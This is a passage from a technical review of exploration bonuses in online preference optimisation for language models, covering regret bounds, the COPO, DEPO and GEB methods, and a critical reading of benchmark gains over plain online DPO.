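Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, keeps the greedy algorithm but measures regret differently. The usual regret compares the whole distribution of responses with that of the optimal policy. Kang's "temperature-zero" regret is the difference in true reward between the best response and the response with the highest fitted reward. A fitted reward can rank the best response first long before it gets every probability right.

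Under this measure, the expected total regret of greedy sampling is at most a constant, however long the run. The same holds for exact online DPO with both responses drawn from the current policy. With a fixed dataset sampled from $\pi_{\rm ref}$, the expected regret shrinks exponentially as the number of comparisons grows.

The proof requires a gap of at least some fixed size between the best and second-best responses to a prompt under every candidate reward. Since the candidates also form a compact set, a wrong top choice then always loses at least a fixed amount of reward, and any candidate that ranks a wrong response first predicts the comparisons measurably worse than the true reward does. The chance that such a candidate still fits best after $t$ comparisons shrinks exponentially in $t$, so the sum of these chances over all rounds is finite.

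But the constant depends on $\beta$ through the same ratio lemma. If rewards lie within $B$ of their average under $\pi_{\rm ref}$, the bound for pairwise comparisons grows like $e^{8B/\beta}$, which exceeds $10^{17}$ when $B=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$. A version of Proposition 2.1 shows that some exponential growth is unavoidable here too. Suppose the candidates are the true reward and one that ranks $b$ above $a$. As long as every pair consists of two $b$s, the comparisons provide no evidence for one reward over the other, and the algorithm may keep ranking the wrong response first.

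The gap condition is hard to justify for text because a good answer usually has many rewordings that are just as good, which makes the gap zero. Kang treats the gap as a difference large enough for users to notice, which suits a short list of distinct candidates better than the set of all possible texts. Nobody can search that whole set for the top-ranked response either, so in practice a system samples some responses from the policy and returns the one with the highest score. If the policy almost never produces a response, the system is unlikely to return it, even if the reward model would rank it first.

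Kang's simulation used six responses, each equally likely under $\pi_{\rm ref}$, with $\beta$ between 1/3 and 1. Total regret levelled off after about 100 rounds. This illustrates the difference between the two measures, but no response was rare, so the simulation could not test the case a bonus is meant to handle.

The bounds compare as follows, without logarithms of the number of candidates and other constants.

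| Algorithm | Feedback | What regret measures | Growth with $T$ | Dependence on $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic, with an explicit uncertainty bonus | rewards or comparisons | shortfall in $J$ | $\log T$, or $\sqrt T$ if smaller | $1/\beta$, or none |
| Greedy, Bradley–Terry model | comparisons | shortfall in $J$ | $\log T$ | $(1/\beta)e^{2/\beta}$ |
| Greedy, general preferences | comparisons | loss to the best opponent | $\log T$ | $(1/\beta)e^{3/\beta}$ |
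| Greedy, bilinear preferences with an exploration policy | comparisons | loss to the best opponent | $(\log T)^2$, or $\sqrt T$ if smaller | $1/\beta$, or none |
| Greedy, with a reward gap | comparisons | reward lost by the top-ranked response | constant | $e^{8B/\beta}$ |

### How small β has to be

The theorems are too loose to say at what $\beta$ a bonus becomes useful, but the closed form gives a rough answer. Consider a kind of answer that $\pi_{\rm ref}$ gives with probability $p$ and whose reward is higher by $\Delta$ than that of its usual answers. (For text, $p$ has to include all the wordings of the answer, because any single long response is extremely rare.)

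The optimal policy gives this answer at least half the time if $p$ is above about $e^{-\Delta/\beta}$. If $p$ is much lower, the KL penalty outweighs the extra reward and there is little to gain from finding it. On the other hand, if training samples $n$ responses in total and $p$ is well above $1/n$, ordinary sampling will come across the answer anyway. A bonus therefore has room to help when

$$e^{-\Delta/\beta}<p<\frac1n,\qquad\text{which is possible only if}\qquad \beta<\frac{\Delta}{\log n}.$$

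A run with 60,000 comparisons samples 120,000 responses, so $\log n$ is 11.7. The table converts the smallest useful $\Delta$ into the rate at which annotators would prefer the rare answer to a usual one.

| $\beta$ | Smallest $\Delta$ that leaves room for a bonus | How often the rare answer must win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7 | 99.999% |
| 1/3 | 3.9 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 76% |
| 0.05 | 0.6 | 64% |
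| 0.01 | 0.1 | 53% |

These limits are approximate because training changes $p$. In the earlier example with A, B and C, one correct update about A made C 75 times rarer. After such an update, greedy sampling can miss answers that were originally more common than $1/n$. Generalisation can also have the opposite effect, if training on comparisons between ordinary answers makes the rare one more likely.

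Xie and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$ in the XPO experiment, as Chen and colleagues did for SE-POPO. This is slightly above the range in which Proposition 2.1 proves that online DPO fails. But that range assumes rewards of 1 and 1/2, and whether online DPO fails depends on the size of the reward gap relative to $\beta$. Multiplying both rewards by five at $\beta=0.1$ gives the same policies and the same delay of 260 rounds as the original example at $\beta=0.02$.

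Whether a bonus could improve on ordinary sampling at $\beta=0.1$ therefore depends on the task. Suppose the best available change to a chatbot's style would win 60 per cent of comparisons, a gap of 0.4. Any style worth adopting at this $\beta$ then has a probability of at least about 2 per cent under $\pi_{\rm ref}$, and a hundred samples will probably contain it. For a correct proof that beats a faulty one 999 times in 1,000, the gap is 6.9, and the optimal policy would usually give the correct proof even if $\pi_{\rm ref}$ found it once in $10^{29}$ attempts. Ordinary sampling would miss correct proofs across nearly all of that range of probabilities. A bonus that only lowers the probability of familiar responses would very probably miss them too, unless the network happened to generalise towards correct proofs.

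SELM and the SE-POPO experiment reset the reference policy after each round. This lowers the effective $\beta$, so three rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ can act like one round at 0.033. At 0.033, the rare answer has to win only 60 per cent of the time for a bonus to be able to help, compared with 76 per cent at 0.1.

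## Bonuses built from counts, past data and other divergences

In XPO and SELM, past comparisons affect the DPO loss but not the bonus. A response that $\pi_{\rm ref}$ produces once in 1,000 samples therefore still counts as unexplored after annotators have judged it 1,000 times. Two later methods try to measure uncertainty from the past data. Count-based online preference optimization (COPO) estimates how often similar responses have appeared, and data-dependent exploration for preference optimization (DEPO) tracks which differences between responses the past comparisons cover. The general exploratory bonus (GEB) still uses $\pi_{\rm ref}$ to measure familiarity but extends the bonus to a family of formulas.

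### COPO: from a confidence bound to a count

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, begin with the kind of confidence bound that bandit algorithms use. They assume a linear reward $r(x,y)=\langle\theta,\phi(x,y)\rangle$ with known features $\phi$ of length at most 1. The comparisons give an estimate of $\theta$ and a region around it that very probably contains the true value. This region is narrow in directions that the comparisons cover and wide in the others. Judging each policy by the most favourable $\theta$ in the region gives

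$$J(\hat r,\pi)+\xi\,\sqrt{\bar\phi_\pi^{\top}(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\bar\phi_\pi}.$$

Here $\bar\phi_\pi$ is the average feature vector of the policy's responses, $\xi$ sets the size of the region and $\lambda$ keeps the matrix invertible. The matrix $\Sigma$ is the sum of $(\phi_w-\phi_l)(\phi_w-\phi_l)^\top$ over past comparisons, where $\phi_w$ and $\phi_l$ are the features of the preferred and rejected responses.

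If every prompt–response pair has a feature of its own, Bai and colleagues reduce the square root to an average of $1/\sqrt{N+\lambda}$, where $N(x,y)$ is the number of times the pair has appeared. COPO then minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\rm DPO}(\pi)-\alpha\,\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,y)+\lambda}}\right].$$

At the paper's setting of $\lambda=0.01$, the bonus is 10 for a response that has never appeared, about 1 after one appearance and 0.1 after 100.

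Suppose again that the policy has one adjustable score per response, and write $b(y)$ for the bonus of a response and $\bar b$ for its average under the policy. The push on the score of $y$ is then $\pi(y|x)\,(b(y)-\bar b)$. The score rises if $y$ has appeared less often than the policy's usual responses, whatever its probability under $\pi_{\rm ref}$. This removes a defect of the original bonus, which amplifies any departure from $\pi_{\rm ref}$. But the factor $\pi(y|x)$ keeps the push small for responses that are improbable under the policy. If a response has probability 0.001 and the full bonus of 10, and all others have a bonus of 0.1, the push on its score is only about 0.01.

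The count formula only approximates the confidence bound. The square root in the bound is the length of an average vector, which is shorter than the vectors' average length when a policy spreads over many responses. With ten equally likely responses that have appeared equally often, the count formula is too large by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.

A more serious problem is that counting how often each response appears leaves out the differences between compared responses, which the matrix $\Sigma$ records. Suppose annotators have compared A with B 100 times and C with D 100 times, but have never compared A or B with C or D. All four responses have a count of 100 and a bonus of 0.1, even though the data contain no information about whether A is better than C.

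### Counting responses that never repeat

Exact counts are useless for text, because a model almost never writes the same long response twice. Bai and colleagues therefore use a coin-flipping network, a technique that Lobel and colleagues developed for reinforcement learning. It works as follows:

1. Each time a response appears in the data, draw a random vector of 20 coin flips, each $+1$ or $-1$.
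2. Train a small network to predict that vector from the language model's last hidden state for the response, using squared error.
3. Square the network's 20 outputs and average them. The result estimates $1/N$.

If a response appears once, the network can learn its vector exactly, and the average square of its entries is 1. If it appears four times with four different vectors, the best prediction is their mean, and the mean of four coin flips has an expected square of 1/4. After $m$ appearances the expected square is $1/m$. With 20 flips in each vector, the estimate is typically off by about 30 per cent, and its square root, which serves as the bonus, is off by about 15 per cent.

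Bai and colleagues considered other ways to count. A density model infers a count from how much seeing an example once more raises that example's predicted probability, but it would have to be trained on responses and updated for each one. Hashing needs an autoencoder and can put unrelated responses in the same bin. Random network distillation, a popular exploration bonus based on prediction error, has no proven relation to a count.

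COPO's rounds otherwise follow SELM's, including the ranking of each new response together with two old ones. The coin-flipping network is trained before each policy update. Since each prompt belongs to one round and gets one new response, nearly every exact count would be 0 or 1. The estimated counts therefore depend almost entirely on how the network generalises between similar hidden states. The training loss doesn't determine the network's output for a response unlike anything in its data.

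A response may look new to such a network without being one that an annotator needs to judge. Zephyr's responses grew longer in the last round, and Bai and colleagues suspect that the bonus encourages longer responses because these differ from earlier ones.

The network also counts generated responses, not comparisons. It counts a response that PairRM ranks second, even though the DPO loss doesn't use that response. The two old responses are not counted, although the data include annotators' preferences between them.

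The sampling also raises a doubt, because the model generated its responses at temperature 0, always taking the most probable next token. According to the appendix, the pipeline stores these responses and the network estimates their counts for the policy update. If the bonus uses only the stored responses, the update raises the probability of each one, because the bonus is always positive. In the exact formula, less novel responses lose probability because they compete with other samples for the same prompt, but here there are no other samples. The update would then make the model's first choice more likely for every prompt, especially where that choice looks unusual.

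### COPO's guarantee and its cost

For linear rewards, Bai and colleagues state a regret bound of order $e^{B}d\sqrt T$ without logarithms, where $d$ is the number of features and $B$ the maximum length of $\theta$. This regret bound applies to the exact confidence bound, not to the coin-flipping network.

The proof has a gap. Both responses in a pair come from the latest policy, and the proof requires each comparison to reduce the uncertainty about what that policy produces. But $\Sigma$ grows only by differences within pairs. If the policy nearly always gives the same response, the difference is nearly always zero, so $\Sigma$ and the uncertainty hardly change. The sum of squared uncertainties then grows in proportion to $T$, while the proof bounds it by about $2d\log(1+T/d)$. XPO avoids this problem by taking the second response from $\pi_{\rm ref}$. The same pairing, with a bonus on differences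 between responses, should close the gap.

The extra computation is modest. The network has layers of 32 and 20 units on top of a 4,096-dimensional hidden state, or about 132,000 weights, and the language model stays frozen while the network trains.

### DEPO: which differences the data cover

DEPO keeps the pairwise structure that a count discards. Zhang, Tang and colleagues describe each pair by the difference $\psi(x,y,y')=\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,y')$ and maintain the matrix

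$$V_t=\lambda I+\sum_{s\le t}\psi_s\psi_s^{\top},\qquad b_t(x,y,y')=w_t\sqrt{\psi(x,y,y')^{\top}\,V_t^{-1}\,\psi(x,y,y')}.$$

The radius $b_t$ bounds the error in the estimated reward gap between $y$ and $y'$, and $w_t$ sets the radius's scale. In the example with A, B, C and D, suppose $\lambda=w_t=1$ and each response has its own feature, scaled so that differences have length 1. The radius is then 0.10 for A against B and 0.71 for A against C, the missing comparison.

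The bonus adds this radius to the predicted reward gap in SE-POPO's bonus, which is the win rate a policy predicts for itself. DEPO maximises the DPO log-likelihood plus $\alpha$ times

$$\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\pi_{\rm sam}}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y)-\hat r(x,y')+b_t(x,y,y')\big)\Big],$$

where $\pi_{\rm sam}$ supplies the second response. A policy can raise this quantity by producing responses whose advantage over the opponent is still uncertain.

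For text, $\phi$ is the average of the frozen reference model's last-layer hidden states over a response, projected at random to 512 dimensions. Each round proceeds as follows:

1. Sample one response from the current policy and one from $\pi_{\rm sam}$, and get a preference between them.
2. Add the pair to the data and its $\psi$ to the matrix, updating $V_t^{-1}$ with a formula that avoids a fresh inversion.
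3. Rescale the radii so that the median pair among past comparisons has a radius of about 0.02.
4. Update the policy, and refresh $\pi_{\rm sam}$ at fixed intervals.

By default, the experiments drew both responses from the current policy. The matrix takes about 2 megabytes, so the main overhead is running the reference model over each response to get its features.

Because of the rescaling in step 3, the median pair has the same radius after a million comparisons as after a thousand. The radius therefore measures uncertainty relative to other pairs, whereas in a confidence bound all radii shrink as data accumulate. Only a smaller $\alpha$ could make the bonus fade.

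### What remains of DEPO's radius in training

To avoid sampling from the policy throughout training, Zhang, Tang and colleagues use only recorded responses and maximise

$$\sum_{s\le t}\sigma\big(\hat r(x_s,y'_s)+b_t(x_s,y_s,y'_s)\big).$$

This drops the part of the bonus that rewarded a policy for producing uncertain responses. The radius does not depend on the policy, so it now acts only through the slope of the logistic function. Adding $b$ to the argument changes that slope by a factor between $e^{-b}$ and $e^{b}$. The slope changes by at most 2 per cent for the median pair and at most 22 per cent for a pair ten times as uncertain.

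The loss was meant to introduce data-dependence, but almost none remains. A larger radius can also weaken the push when it should strengthen it. This happens when the implicit reward of $y'$ is zero, as at the start of training, because the logistic function is steepest at zero.

The sign is also odd, because the update as printed raises the probability of the opponent's response $y'$, while XPO's and SE-POPO's bonuses lower it. The exact bonus contains $-\hat r(x,y')$, so the plus sign may be a misprint. With a minus sign, the term would be close to SE-POPO's, and the radius would still only adjust its slope.

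### DEPO's regret bound

The theorem covers the exact bonus. Its general bound on win-rate regret contains the term $e^{O(S)}d\sqrt T$, where $S$ limits the size of the reward parameters. Zhang, Tang and colleagues then add a diversity condition, under which the average of $\psi\psi^\top$ in every round is at least $\gamma$ in every direction. That replaces the term with

$$e^{O(S)}\sqrt d\left(\sqrt{T/\gamma}+\frac{1}{\gamma^{2}}\right).$$

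This bound can improve on the worst case only by logarithmic factors, although they present it as one that adapts to the data and can be tighter. Every $\psi$ has length at most 1, so its average squared length is at most 1, and the condition divides this among $d$ directions. Hence $\gamma\le1/d$, and $\sqrt{dT/\gamma}$ is at least $d\sqrt T$, which was the bound without the condition. At $d=512$ the second term alone is at least 5.9 million, while regret in win rates cannot exceed 60,000 over 60,000 rounds.

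The condition also assumes much of the exploration that a bonus is meant to produce. A policy stuck on one response generates pairs with $\psi=0$, which violates the condition. The proof also equates the reward implied by the trained policy with the maximum-likelihood estimate, although the bonus is meant to pull the policy away from that estimate.

### GEB: a family of bonuses for many divergences

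Li and colleagues change the formula instead of the evidence behind it. They also let the penalty that keeps the policy near $\pi_{\rm ref}$ vary, replacing the KL divergence with $\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\rm ref}}[f(\pi/\pi_{\rm ref})]$, where

$$f(u)=\frac{u^{a}-au-(1-a)}{a(a-1)},\qquad 0\le a\le 1.$$

This becomes the usual KL penalty as $a\to1$ and the KL divergence in the opposite direction as $a\to0$. At $a=1/2$ it is the Hellinger distance.

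The usual bonus is the best value achievable under the reward $r$. GEB uses the best value under a modified reward that may also depend on $\pi_{\rm ref}$. Designers need not write this reward down. They choose a positive function $u$ of $\pi(y|x)$ and $\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)$, and the bonus to maximise is

$$\mathcal L_{\rm bonus}=\beta\,\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\rm ref}}\big[u f'(u)-f(u)\big]=\frac{\beta}{a}\,\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\rm ref}}\big[u^{a}-1\big].$$

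Inserting $f$ gives the second form. With $u=\pi/\pi_{\rm ref}$ and $a=1$, the average of $u$ is always 1, so the bonus vanishes. Li and colleagues say the same cancellation occurs in VPO and SELM.

Theorem 4.2 states when a choice of $u$ meets their definition of optimism, by which the derivative of the bonus with respect to $\pi$ must fall as $\pi_{\rm ref}$ rises. It requires $u>a$ and

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial\pi}+\pi_{\rm ref}\frac{\partial^2u}{\partial\pi\,\partial\pi_{\rm ref}}+\frac{(a-1)\,\pi_{\rm ref}}{u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial\pi}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial\pi_{\rm ref}}<0.$$

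If $u$ depends on $\pi$ alone, the last two terms are zero, so any strictly decreasing function of $\pi$ qualifies. Under the KL penalty, leaving out constants, $u=2-\pi$ gives the bonus $\mathbb E_{\pi_{\rm ref}}[-\pi(y|x)]$, and $u=1/\pi$ gives $\mathbb E_{\pi_{\rm ref}}[1/\pi(y|x)]$. With $u=1/\pi$ and $a\to0$, the bonus is $\mathbb E_{\pi_{\rm ref}}[-\log\pi]$, which XPO and SELM use.

The condition does not ensure exploration. In the earlier example, $\pi_{\rm ref}$ gives $y_1$, $y_2$ and the untested $y_3$ probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. The table shows the expected push on each score at the start of training, when $\pi=\pi_{\rm ref}$, leaving out $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

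| Bonus averaged over $\pi_{\rm ref}$ | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log\pi$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $-\pi$ | −0.053 | +0.048 | +0.005 |
| $1/\pi$ | +0.80 | +0.17 | −0.97 |

All three satisfy Theorem 4.2, but only $-\pi$ moves $y_3$ in the intended direction. $1/\pi$ sharply lowers the probability of $y_3$, because making a rare response rarer is an easy way to increase an average of $1/\pi$. The theorem allows this because the definition compares responses with equal $\pi$ but different $\pi_{\rm ref}$, and no such responses exist at the start of training, when $\pi = \pi_{\rm ref}$.

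In practice, Li and colleagues apply the bonus only to rejected responses. This restriction may help explain why all three of their versions found a rarely sampled best arm in a simulated bandit with 1,000 arms, where plain DPO settled on a worse one. However, the bonus lowers the probability of the responses it covers, so it would discourage exploration if those responses were the underexplored ones. This contradicts their justification for the restriction, which is that rejected responses lie in low-probability regions and the bonus therefore keeps its optimistic direction.

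GEB has no regret bound. In each round, it samples two responses, ranks them with a reward model and minimises the DPO loss minus $\alpha$ times the bonus. For other values of $a$, a generalised DPO loss replaces the usual one. The bonus uses the log-probabilities of rejected responses, which the loss already requires, so it adds almost no computation.

### The probability of a long response

For a bandit arm, $\pi(y|x)$ is usually large enough to compute with directly. For a 300-token response with a typical probability of 0.7 per token, $\pi(y|x)$ is about $3\times10^{-47}$ and its inverse is about $3\times10^{46}$. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the probability rounds to zero and its inverse overflows to infinity.

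The GEB paper does not explain in its text or appendix what its code computes instead of the raw probability, but the raw probability is not compatible with the reported settings. In one experiment, the weight $\alpha$ was 50 for the $-\pi$ bonus and 0.05 for the $1/\pi$ bonus. With raw probabilities, the first bonus would have no effect and the second would be far larger than the DPO loss. Yet Li and colleagues report that training works well when the bonus is between a millionth and a hundredth of the loss.

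A per-token average is one natural replacement. It would make the two quantities 0.7 and 1.4 in this example, and Theorem 4.2 would still apply because the average increases with $\pi$. The choice affects which responses the bonus pushes down and how strongly, so it belongs in the definition of the method.

A simplification in the derivation makes the problem worse. Under the KL penalty, the exact best value is $\beta\log\mathbb E_{\pi_{\rm ref}}[u]$. Li and colleagues replace it with $\beta(\mathbb E_{\pi_{\rm ref}}[u]-1)$, arguing that both lead to the same policies when optimised alone. But training adds the bonus to a loss, so its size matters. For the 300-token response with $u=1/\pi$ and $\beta=0.1$, the exact expression is about 11 and the simplified one is about $3\times10^{45}$.

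### Rare is not the same as uncertain

GEB's analysis uses $\pi_{\rm ref}$ in place of $\pi_s$, the mixture of all past policies, and Li and colleagues mention intermediate checkpoints as an alternative. The substitution is exact in the first round. Suppose a response has probability 0.001 under $\pi_{\rm ref}$ but 0.5 under the policies of rounds two and three. Its average probability over the three rounds is 0.33, but it still appears almost unexplored under $\pi_{\rm ref}$. Resetting $\pi_{\rm ref}$ each round ignores the earlier rounds instead, so a response that was common in round one but has since become rare appears unexplored again.

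Even $\pi_s$ would record only how often responses were sampled. A response can be common and still untested if it keeps coming second in a three-way ranking, or if both responses in its pairs are usually the same. The methods treat these cases differently:

| Bonus | Rare under $\pi_{\rm ref}$, compared many times | Common under $\pi_{\rm ref}$, never compared with another response |
|---|---|---|
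| XPO and SELM | still favoured once the policy exceeds $\pi_{\rm ref}$ | pushed down as familiar |
| GEB with $-\pi$ | hardly pushed down | pushed down hard |
| COPO | small bonus if the policy generated it often | small bonus if the policy generated it often |
| DEPO, exact bonus | small radius | large radius |
| DEPO, as trained | small radius | large radius, with little effect on the update |

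The error in the first column is often tolerable because the DPO loss includes many comparisons that counteract a mistaken bonus. In the second column, the loss contains no evidence about the response. XPO's bonus can therefore lower the probability of a good response before anyone has compared it with an alternative, and each reduction makes a later comparison less likely.

Only DEPO's exact bonus separates the two cases, because it is computed from pairs of responses. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, likewise argue that optimistic sampling can leave the most informative reward differences uncertain. Choosing which comparison to request matters as much as choosing which response to generate, but XPO fixes the comparison in advance by pairing every new response with one from $\pi_{\rm ref}$.

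Uncertainty measured from hidden states can be too low when two responses differ by only a few tokens. For example, a correct 300-token proof and a copy with one wrong sign can have nearly the same average hidden state. The difference between the averages, $\psi$, is then close to zero, and so is DEPO's radius for the pair, even if no annotator has ever compared a correct proof with a flawed one.

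## Benchmark results against online DPO

Researchers usually test these bonuses by training two models on the same prompts, one with the bonus and one with plain iterative DPO, and comparing their benchmark scores. After three rounds of training, models trained with XPO, VPO and SELM have scored between 0 and 2 points higher than those trained with plain DPO on the most common benchmark, which runs from 0 to 100. Two runs of the same method with different random seeds can differ by more than that.

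### The benchmarks and their noise

Most comparisons use AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 prompts. GPT-4 Turbo judges each response against one it wrote itself, and the score is the percentage of comparisons that the tested model wins. Because the judge tends to favour long responses, researchers usually quote a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the score would be if both responses were equally long. Arena-Hard works similarly, with 500 harder prompts. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades the answers to 80 two-turn questions from 1 to 10.

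The limited number of prompts is one source of noise. At a win rate of 28 per cent, the standard error is up to 1.6 points on AlpacaEval and about 2 points on Arena-Hard. Part of this error cancels when two models are compared on the same prompts.

Training is another source of variation in the scores, and Xie and colleagues warn that runs with different seeds can differ by as much as 3 to 4 points on both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. They lacked the resources for a fuller evaluation. If the standard deviation between runs were 1.5 points, which would fit their warning, two runs of the same method would differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time. An experiment would then need about nine runs of each method to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gain of 2 points.

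### XPO, SELM and VPO after each round

The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the bonus first and plain iterative DPO second.

| Bonus | Starting model | Prompts | Labeller | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 20,000 per round | preference model, 8 billion parameters | 22.14 / 23.27 | 24.65 / 23.68 | 29.35 / 27.33 |
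| SELM | Zephyr 7B | UltraFeedback, a third per round | PairRM, 0.4 billion | 20.52 / 20.53 | 21.84 / 22.12 | 24.25 / 22.19 |
| SELM | Llama 3 8B Instruct | UltraFeedback, a third per round | PairRM | 31.09 / 30.89 | 33.53 / 33.91 | 34.67 / 33.17 |
| VPO | Zephyr 7B | UltraFeedback, a quarter per round | PairRM | 22.53 / 20.53 | 21.84 / 22.12 | 22.15 / 22.19 |

The third-round differences average 1.4 points. If each score came from one run and runs vary as assumed above, the standard error of this average is about 1.2 points, accounting for the Zephyr baseline that SELM and VPO share. The results are therefore consistent with either a small real gain or no gain.

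Most of the improvement over the starting models comes from the training loop that both methods share. In the XPO experiment, the starting model scored 9.08. Three rounds of plain DPO added 18 points, and the bonus added another 2. Zhang and colleagues highlight a 16.24-point gain for SELM over the starting Zephyr model, but plain DPO accounts for 14.18 of those points.

In round one, both methods learn from the same kind of data, because the bonus has not yet affected the model that generates the new responses. Exploration can help only from round two onwards. Any difference between the methods at the end of round one must come from noise or from the direct effect of the bonus term on training.

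#### XPO

XPO's gains at least appear in the later rounds, as expected. It was 1.1 points behind DPO after the first round, 1.0 ahead after the second and 2.0 ahead after the third. On Arena-Hard it scored 18.7, 23.2 and 27.2 over the three rounds, compared with 19.2, 20.1 and 24.9 for DPO. All of these differences are within the range Xie and colleagues report across seeds.

The coefficient on XPO's bonus is zero in round three, so both runs minimise the plain DPO loss in that round. Any real advantage in the final scores must therefore come from earlier rounds, through the comparisons collected or the model weights carried forward. This tests exploration more cleanly than a final round with the bonus still on would. But in the first two rounds, the bonus's initial gradient was thousands of times smaller than that of the DPO loss, so the bonus may have had little more effect than a new random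 seed would.

Xie and colleagues also compared XPO with DPO on nine academic benchmarks. XPO scored higher on all five in their main table, most clearly on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), where it scored 75.97 against 72.93. DPO scored higher on all four in their appendix, with the largest gap on TruthfulQA, 61.79 against 59.74. Across all nine, XPO averaged 59.61 and DPO 59.47. The bonus therefore made almost no difference overall, and the main table alone gives too favourable a picture.

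Xie and colleagues left these scores and the experiment that produced them out of the version they published at ICLR 2025, where they describe their focus as purely theoretical. They still describe XPO as highly practical, but the evidence for a benefit on language models is only in the preprint.

#### SELM

Zhang and colleagues compared SELM with a strong baseline, iterative DPO. They tuned the shared settings for iterative DPO and not for SELM, so SELM is unlikely to have won because of a badly tuned baseline.

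On both models, SELM was level with DPO or slightly behind it after two rounds, and its whole advantage appeared in the third. On Llama 3, DPO's score fell by 0.7 points in that round, so SELM finished 1.5 points above DPO's final score but only 0.8 above its best.

The strength of the bonus is another reason to doubt the Llama 3 result. Zhang and colleagues used $\alpha=0.0001$ for Llama 3, a value that gave behaviour very similar to plain DPO when they varied $\alpha$ on Zephyr. Llama 3 may respond more strongly to the same weight, but the simpler explanation is that much of its 1.5-point gain is noise.

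SELM also scored higher than DPO on MT-Bench, with 7.61 to 7.46 on Zephyr and 8.25 to 8.18 on Llama 3. Its average on six academic benchmarks was 0.5 points higher than DPO's on Zephyr and 0.2 higher on Llama 3. Zhang and colleagues describe all the chat scores as averages over three runs in one place, but only the MT-Bench scores in another. They give no measure of spread, and it is unclear whether they repeated the training or only the evaluation. If they trained each model three times, the Zephyr result would be considerably stronger evidence than a result from a single run.

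#### VPO

In the Zephyr experiment, VPO shows no sign of a lasting gain over DPO on AlpacaEval 2. After three rounds, it was 0.04 points behind. Cen and colleagues describe VPO as beating DPO because its best score, 22.53, is higher than DPO's best, 22.19, but VPO reached that score in round one, before the bonus could have improved the data. On MT-Bench, VPO finished at 7.61 and DPO at 7.46, the same 0.15-point advantage that SELM had.

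Three features of this comparison make it hard to interpret:

- Cen and colleagues did not train a DPO baseline for it. They took the DPO scores from the SELM paper, so differences between the two groups' training and evaluation could affect the result.
- They tried two ways of forming pairs and reported the better checkpoint. If both ways are equally good and scores vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, picking the higher one adds 0.8 points on average.
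- VPO's length-controlled and raw win rates for round two, 21.84 and 18.78, are identical to SELM's. The average response lengths differ by only two characters. This could be a coincidence, but a copying error seems more likely, in which case VPO's real round-two scores are unknown.

The February 2025 revision of their paper still contains these figures.

Cen and colleagues ran their own online DPO baseline in their other online experiment, which trained a PaLM 2 model to summarise posts. They tracked win rates against the fine-tuned starting model throughout training. VPO's win rate fluctuated more than online DPO's, especially with the larger $\alpha$ of 0.1, but ended higher. VPO's summaries also beat online DPO's in a direct comparison, by more at $\alpha=0.1$ than at 0.01. They suggest that VPO's more varied data slow learning at first and help later.

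One would expect that pattern from exploration, and the larger effect at the larger $\alpha$ supports this explanation. But the fluctuations are a reason for caution, because they make the result of a direct comparison depend on when training stops. A method with larger swings looks better if the checkpoints compared are near one of its peaks.

### A rerun of all three bonuses

Li and colleagues compared their method, GEB, with XPO, VPO, SELM and plain DPO under the same training conditions. They ran three rounds on Mistral 7B Instruct and a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, using UltraFeedback prompts and an 8-billion-parameter reward model for labelling. For each held-out prompt, they drew 64 responses, then measured the average reward and the win rate against the starting model. The last three rows are versions of GEB, named after the function $u$ that defines the bonus.

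| | Mistral, win rate | Mistral, reward | Llama 3, win rate | Llama 3, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.42 | 0.7480 | 73.11 | 0.8050 |
| SELM | 77.56 | 0.7530 | 74.19 | 0.8126 |
| XPO | 79.71 | 0.7492 | 72.40 | 0.8119 |
| VPO | 78.57 | 0.7426 | 71.61 | 0.7971 |
| GEB, $2-\pi$ | 81.00 | 0.7542 | 74.34 | 0.8156 |
| GEB, $1/\pi$ | 80.00 | 0.7554 | 74.76 | 0.8102 |
| GEB, $\operatorname{arctanh}(1-\pi)+1$ | 79.71 | 0.7559 | 74.98 | 0.8080 |

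Across two models, the three older bonuses (SELM, XPO and VPO) had a higher win rate than DPO in three of six cases, and their win rate was 0.1 points lower on average. None clearly beat DPO's win rate on both models. SELM and XPO had a slightly higher average reward than DPO on both models, and VPO had a slightly lower one on both. The direction of the effect depends on the measure. On Llama 3, for example, XPO had a higher average reward than DPO but a lower win rate.

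These results deserve more weight than a method's first test in one respect, because the group had no stake in making XPO, VPO or SELM look good. But it did have a competing method to promote, and a badly tuned weight can make a bonus look useless. The rerun shows that the 2-point gains from the original papers do not reappear reliably when the model, the labeller and the test change, but it does not show that the older bonuses have no effect.

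GEB's results are more consistent. Its gains over DPO in the table range from 1.2 to 2.6 points. Li and colleagues also replaced the KL penalty with two other divergences, and all 18 GEB runs had a higher win rate than the matching run without a bonus, by 0.3 to 3.0 points. Each of the six combinations of model and divergence had three GEB runs and one run without a bonus. If the bonus made no difference, the run without it would have the lowest win rate in all six combinations only about once in 4,000 such experiments.

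However, tuning could account for much of this. Li and colleagues tried several weights for the bonus, and plain DPO has no such weight to tune. If all runs were equally good and each GEB score were the best of four, plain DPO would still come last in all six combinations about 8 per cent of the time by chance.

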